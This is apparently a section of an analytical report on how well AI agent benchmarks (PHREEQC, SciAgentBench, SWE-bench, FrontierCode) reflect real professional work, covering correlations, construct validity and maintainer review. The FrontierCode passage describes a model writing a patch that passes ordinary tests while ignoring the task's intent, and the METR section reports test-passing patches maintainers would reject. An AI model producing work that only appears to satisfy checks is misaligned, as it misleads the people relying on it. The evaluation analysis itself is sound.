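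Setting up a PHREEQC simulation requires knowledge of both chemistry and the program's commands, and it is difficult to tell which an agent lacks when it makes a mistake. An agent that leaves out the `charge` keyword may not understand that a solution has to be electrically neutral, or may just not know that PHREEQC needs this instruction. The program runs either way and produces a plausible number. An expert who reviewed GPT-5.4's 55 errors attributed 33 to a confident but wrong set-up and only three to a failed simulation. Syntax errors seem to be a minor cause, probably because an error message gives the agent a chance to fix them. Researchers could distinguish gaps in chemistry from gaps in command knowledge by giving agents a guide to the commands that contains no chemistry, but neither PHREEQC study includes this test.

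A human comparison suggests that the questions are hard for specialists too. A PHREEQC user with eight years of experience answered 60 of 75 sound questions correctly in about four and a half hours, got two wrong and declined to answer the other 13, mostly because no option matched the simulation. On the same questions with text output, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 67 correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 64 and GPT-5.2 answered 51. The agents had to choose one of the four options, and guessing on the 13 unanswered questions would have given the human about three more correct answers. One participant isn't enough to set a standard, but the result suggests that the Claude models' scores reflect more than skill with software.

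In SciAgentBench, the tools supply much of the expertise. In one task, the agent has to find which of four molecules best fits a binding pocket. The prompt gives the formula for the score, and the tools turn the names into molecular structures and measure their shapes. The agent mainly has to call these tools in a sensible order and recover from errors, and many models did this badly. The median model responded to about a third of error messages, and models switched to a different approach in about 15% of cases. A small Qwen model averaged 16.55 tool calls per task, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41. These failures resemble those of agents on general benchmarks.

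SciWorkBench also rewards careful file handling. In the catalyst task, 20 of the 100 points are for checking the data, including reporting that the source tables contain 492,284 numerical cells. Another 30 are for reconstructing specific numbers, and 25 are for comparing the explanations and reaching a conclusion. The scaffold also has a large effect on scores. Moving from Codex to Claude Code raised GLM-5.3-Flash's average by 14 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 15, although the move gave neither model new scientific knowledge. Still, some of the failures the researchers reviewed seem more scientific. Agents often knew a relevant method but applied it to data with the wrong structure, and they checked whether their code ran more often than whether the result made sense.

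In TriPhysBench, models have more trouble choosing the right quantities than the right formula. Sun and colleagues examined three models closely and found that the formula was a serious weakness in 6–34% of solutions and the choice of quantities in 56–92%, depending on the model and type of question. The models usually used a suitable formula but put in the wrong speed, mass or dimension. This supports the view that finding valid inputs is a distinct part of quantitative work, although much of the difficulty here is in measuring things in a video, which doesn't require specialist knowledge.

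Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether scientific tool use is just general tool use. They trained a small model on solutions that used scientific tools, and its SciAgentBench score rose from 23.4% to 30.1%. Training the same model on tools such as web search and calendars lowered its score to 18.5%. Scientific tool use therefore seems to require something that models don't learn from ordinary tool use. But the scientific training used the same environment as the test, so familiarity with its interfaces may explain part of the gain. Training on physics alone also raised the chemistry score from 28.6% to 31.5%, which is more likely to come from habits such as checking constraints than from knowledge of chemistry.

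## Whether domain scores add information, and how they relate to real work

Each domain benchmark described so far covers a small area, such as water chemistry or the rules of one invented bank. The case for building more depends partly on how much work the existing tests leave out.

### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. They sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and used GPT-5 to match each one to entries in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. One task could match several occupations. Two people checked 90 of the tasks, and their agreement with GPT-5 was about 90%. The researchers compared the number of matches for each of 1,016 occupations with that occupation's employment and pay.

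| Benchmark | Share of job families covered | Share of work activities covered |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 17.4% | 29.3% |
| WebArena | 39.1% | 43.9% |
| GDPval | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| All 43 benchmarks together | 56.5% | 85.4% |

O*NET has 23 job families, so SWE-bench touches three of them, WebArena nine and GDPval 11. The study doesn't include ToolBench.

Computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 7.6% of US workers, received far more matches than any other occupational family. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports 8,622 matches, taken from the study's chart, which would be about 45% of the study's total of 19,179. That share is rough because the published numbers are not fully consistent. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists 676 matches for management, or 3.5% of the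 same total, while Wang and colleagues put management at 1.4%.

Comparing 45% with 7.6% also makes the mismatch look worse than it is, since many of the other jobs are physical and no test of software agents could cover them. Office professions are a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work, 70% of legal work, and 71% of architecture and engineering work is digital, but legal work received 0.3% of the matches, and architecture and engineering 0.7%. They attribute the pattern to benchmark makers' preference for tasks that are easy to state and check.

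The benchmarks also cover work activities unevenly. Most of the effort goes into "getting information" and "working with computers", which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each activity is weighted by its importance to each job. The benchmarks hardly cover dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job.

This is good evidence for the critics' claim about range, with two reservations. The researchers took about 300 tasks from each of the larger benchmarks, so the shares depend on which benchmarks they chose, not on how much people use them. They also matched tasks by subject, so the study can't show how much specialist knowledge the tasks need. Adding a product to an online shop, for example, might count as sales work without requiring anything a salesperson knows. Wang and colleagues also partly accept an argument for programming benchmarks, that because people in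 many fields use software, an agent that programs well can speed up other work.

### How well benchmark makers justify their claims

A benchmark can cover an occupation and still fail to measure whether an agent could do the job. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) studies how benchmark makers handle this problem of construct validity. For the paper, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

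Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Of all the papers, 32.4% compared models with people, 31.2% compared the test with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because some of the judgements are subjective. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

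The review recommends that a benchmark measure only the intended ability, and that its makers separately test any other skill it depends on. On PHREEQC-MCQ-200, for example, GPT-5.2 lost 9.4 points on identical simulations because of how it received the output. A single accuracy score would have made that loss look like weaker chemistry ability.

### When a new score adds information

Psychologists have long asked a similar question about intelligence tests, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies their answer to language models. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should differ somewhere (discriminant validity). A chemistry benchmark that always agreed with SWE-bench would fail the second requirement, because anyone who knew a model's SWE-bench score could work out its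 chemistry score without running the test.

More generally, a new score splits into two parts:

new score = the score predicted from existing benchmarks + a remainder

Only the remainder is new information. It reflects any real difference in specialist ability, but also chance, including sampling error from a small set of questions.

The table shows invented scores for six models. The last column is the domain score predicted from the general score by the best-fitting straight line, 24 + 0.558 × (general score − 56).

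| Model | General benchmark | Domain benchmark | Predicted domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 31% | 37.4% |
| B | 76% | 43% | 35.2% |
| C | 60% | 22% | 26.2% |
| D | 50% | 24% | 20.7% |
| E | 40% | 17% | 15.1% |
| F | 30% | 7% | 9.5% |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.90, so they share 81% of their variance (0.90² = 0.81). That is a very close relationship by the usual standards, and the general benchmark does separate strong models from weak ones. But it ranks A first and B second, and the domain benchmark reverses that order. From the general scores, we would predict that A leads by about two points on the domain benchmark, whereas B leads by 12. A buyer's choice between A and B therefore depends on the 19% of variance that the benchmarks don't share.

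A correlation also depends only on how the models score relative to one another, not on how often they succeed. If every domain score in the table were half as high, the correlation would still be 0.90, but the best model would complete 21.5% of the tasks instead of 43%. A company therefore can't use the correlation to determine whether a model that fixes 80% of bugs will handle 80% of its insurance claims.

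The opposite mistake is to treat every remainder as expertise. Suppose that two benchmarks measure the same ability, but noise limits the correlation between separate runs of each benchmark to 0.9. Their expected correlation with each other is then √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.9. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore consistent with either a real difference between models or noise alone. Repeating the domain test would help distinguish these cases, because a real advantage for B should show up again.

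### The general factor

Real benchmarks agree less closely than the invented ones, but they still agree a lot. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across fewer than 20 benchmarks, which corresponds to about 53% of the variance in ranks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, although a later passage reverses the two figures.

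Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first such sum, which Epoch calls general capability, captures about half of the variation. Every listed benchmark has a positive weight in it, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23. The largest weight, 0.30, belongs to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

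That last figure is hard to reconcile with the critics' view. GPQA Diamond requires far more scientific knowledge than SWE-bench, yet its scores follow the general factor more closely. A test can require real expertise and still add little information about which model is best, because the models that know more science are mostly the ones that do better at everything else.

The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. It gives high weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Several Claude models are at one end and GPT-5 is at the other, which is why it is called "Claudiness". So benchmarks contain some information beyond general capability. But this component reflects the ability to act as an agent rather than knowledge of a profession, so it only indirectly supports the claim that domain-specific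 benchmarks measure something the established ones miss.

#### Why the correlations may be too high

The results depend heavily on which models the analysis includes. Epoch AI points out that if a benchmark has results for both GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, its scores will tend to correlate with those of any other benchmark that covers such a long period, because almost any test ranks those two models the same way. Buyers choose among models that are much closer in ability.

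The earlier example can show how much this matters. Divide the variance in the domain scores into 100 units, 81 of which are shared with the general benchmark. If the leading models' general scores are only a third as spread out, the shared variance shrinks to a ninth, while the rest stays the same:

- Shared: 81 ÷ 9 = 9 units
- Not shared: 19 units
- Share in common: 9 ÷ (9 + 19) ≈ 32%

A correlation of 0.9 among all models then falls to about 0.57 among the leading ones. This assumes that domain scores scatter as widely around the prediction for strong models as for weak ones.

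Another weakness is that few models have scores on every benchmark. Epoch filled the gaps in its component analysis with estimates based on similar models, which could make the scores look more orderly than they are.

Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found only one. It argues that such analyses need tests diverse enough to cover nearly all the relevant abilities, and that nobody yet knows what that set of tests would be for AI. If a collection contains few tests of law or nursing, a single factor may reflect that gap. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Models could therefore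 be poor at whole areas of work even if benchmarks show a strong general factor.

### Rating what each task demands

ADeLe, a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), starts from the tasks instead of the scores. According to *Scales++* (2025), it uses GPT-4o to rate each task from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Several scales are for knowledge, with separate ones for natural, social, applied and formal science and for everyday customs. Others cover quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information.

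The ratings give each benchmark a profile of what it demands. Researchers then look at how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives the model a profile of abilities. By comparing the two profiles, they can predict whether the model will succeed at a task it has never attempted.

ADeLe's ratings suit the critics' argument better than correlations do. WebArena's shampoo task would presumably rate close to zero for natural science and quantitative reasoning, while the PHREEQC question about acid would rate high on both. If a professionally themed benchmark had much the same knowledge ratings as SWE-bench, it would be specialised only in its subject matter. ADeLe could also explain why two models rank in a different order on a domain test, for example because one is better at difficult calculations.

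For agents, though, the ratings are incomplete because GPT-4o rates only the text of the prompt, and much of an agent's work depends on information the prompt leaves out. The Django report about an "embedded null byte" doesn't explain the crash, and a customer's request to close a credit card doesn't include the bank's procedure. A rater would need to see the environment and a correct solution, and would need enough expertise to recognise what specialist tasks require.

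### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Software is a convenient field for comparing test scores with professional judgement, because open-source projects already have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, made this comparison in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that agents had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

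METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, without telling them who or what had written any of the patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores before this adjustment and still 24 points lower after it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and that the maintainers would have merged patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

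Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which fits what the audits found about weak tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing patches, 61 and 63, but GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality in the reviews.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. Clearer instructions about style might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers also had to work without their usual automatic checks. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model dates from 2025, so the gap between test scores and acceptance rates may have changed. The data are too noisy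 to show whether it is growing. Acceptance rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but for the models that were the best of their time the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### FrontierCode 2.0

METR's method is too slow to repeat for every new model. *Introducing FrontierCode*, by Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes an attempt to write the maintainers' standards down once and apply them automatically. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to infer more from the codebase.

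For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning that failing them would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Programs check whatever can be automated, including whether the agent's own tests fail on the original code, as useful tests should. Language models judge matters such as readability.

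In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the program's error channel. The output looks the same on screen, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. But if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the first line of a warning would end up in a different place from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

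Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
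| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Scores on the two versions have a correlation of about 0.94 across these eight models, so they share about 88% of the variance. That is unsurprising for two tests from the same company, but the average score still fell from 48.5% to 28.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 lost nine points, while SWE-2 lost 26 and dropped from third place to sixth. The older scores were a good guide to which models would lead, but they predicted each model's new score poorly.

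Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 in November. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on the other criteria, so this score is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. The share that clears every blocker must be at least 49.1%. If those patches earned 80% of the available points on average, for example, the share would be 49.1 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 61%.

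Maintainers also haven't read every patch. The score predicts what they would decide, and it depends on whether they thought of the right criteria in advance. Cognition has a commercial interest in coding benchmarks. When it launched the first version, it had no plans to publish the tasks, so outsiders can't check them for faults, as with GDPval's private tasks.

#### The same check in other professions

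FrontierCode is effectively a domain-specific benchmark, since it tests code against the standards of particular projects and the judgement of experienced developers. An equivalent study of PHREEQC-MCQ-200 would give practising geochemists the simulations behind the agents' correct answers and ask whether they would use them in a client report. A geochemist might reject a simulation that produces the right pH from an assumption that doesn't suit the site.

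GDPval is the closest of the broader tests to real work because professionals judge the output, but a document can win a comparison and still not be usable. METR suspects that GDPval-AA, the version run by Artificial Analysis, overstates usefulness in much the same way as SWE-bench Verified. That is a reasonable guess, but METR tested only code.

### General ability or local tests

There is a strong statistical case that general ability explains most of the differences between models. An index based on 39 benchmarks averages out many of the faults and lucky guesses that affect any one of them, while a domain test may have only 37 scenarios or 98 tasks. If a small domain benchmark ranks two similar models differently from the index, chance is often the most likely reason.

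It is less clear what the general factor means for untested work. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in a profession that no developer has trained for, a better general model would improve results in the deep world and might not in the contingent one.

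Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees the heavy spending on training data for particular industries as potentially stronger evidence, though that training might also generalise well. It proposes testing whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general factor. A good domain-specific benchmark could be used for this test.

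The argument for local tests holds whether or not domain scores add information beyond general ones. A bank that wants an agent to waive fees needs to know how often it will waive one wrongly under the bank's own rules and in its own software. Mistakes are also more serious in some tasks than in others, so a 90% success rate may be excellent for drafting replies that a person will check but unacceptable for moving money.

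The two approaches can work together. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark in its index that gives the expected score for a model of any general ability. The curves have a standard S-shape:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − b)))

Here *C* is the model's general capability, *b* is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. For example, two benchmarks might both have *a* = 1, with *b* = 0 for the easier one and *b* = 2 for the harder one.

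| General capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |

Both benchmarks put the three models in the same order, so general capability fully explains the ranking. But finding the value of *b* for the harder benchmark requires running some models on it. A company could therefore test several models on its own tasks, fit a curve and use the general index to estimate how the next model will do. It would need to test again whenever it changed its rules, tools or scaffold, because any of these can move the curve.
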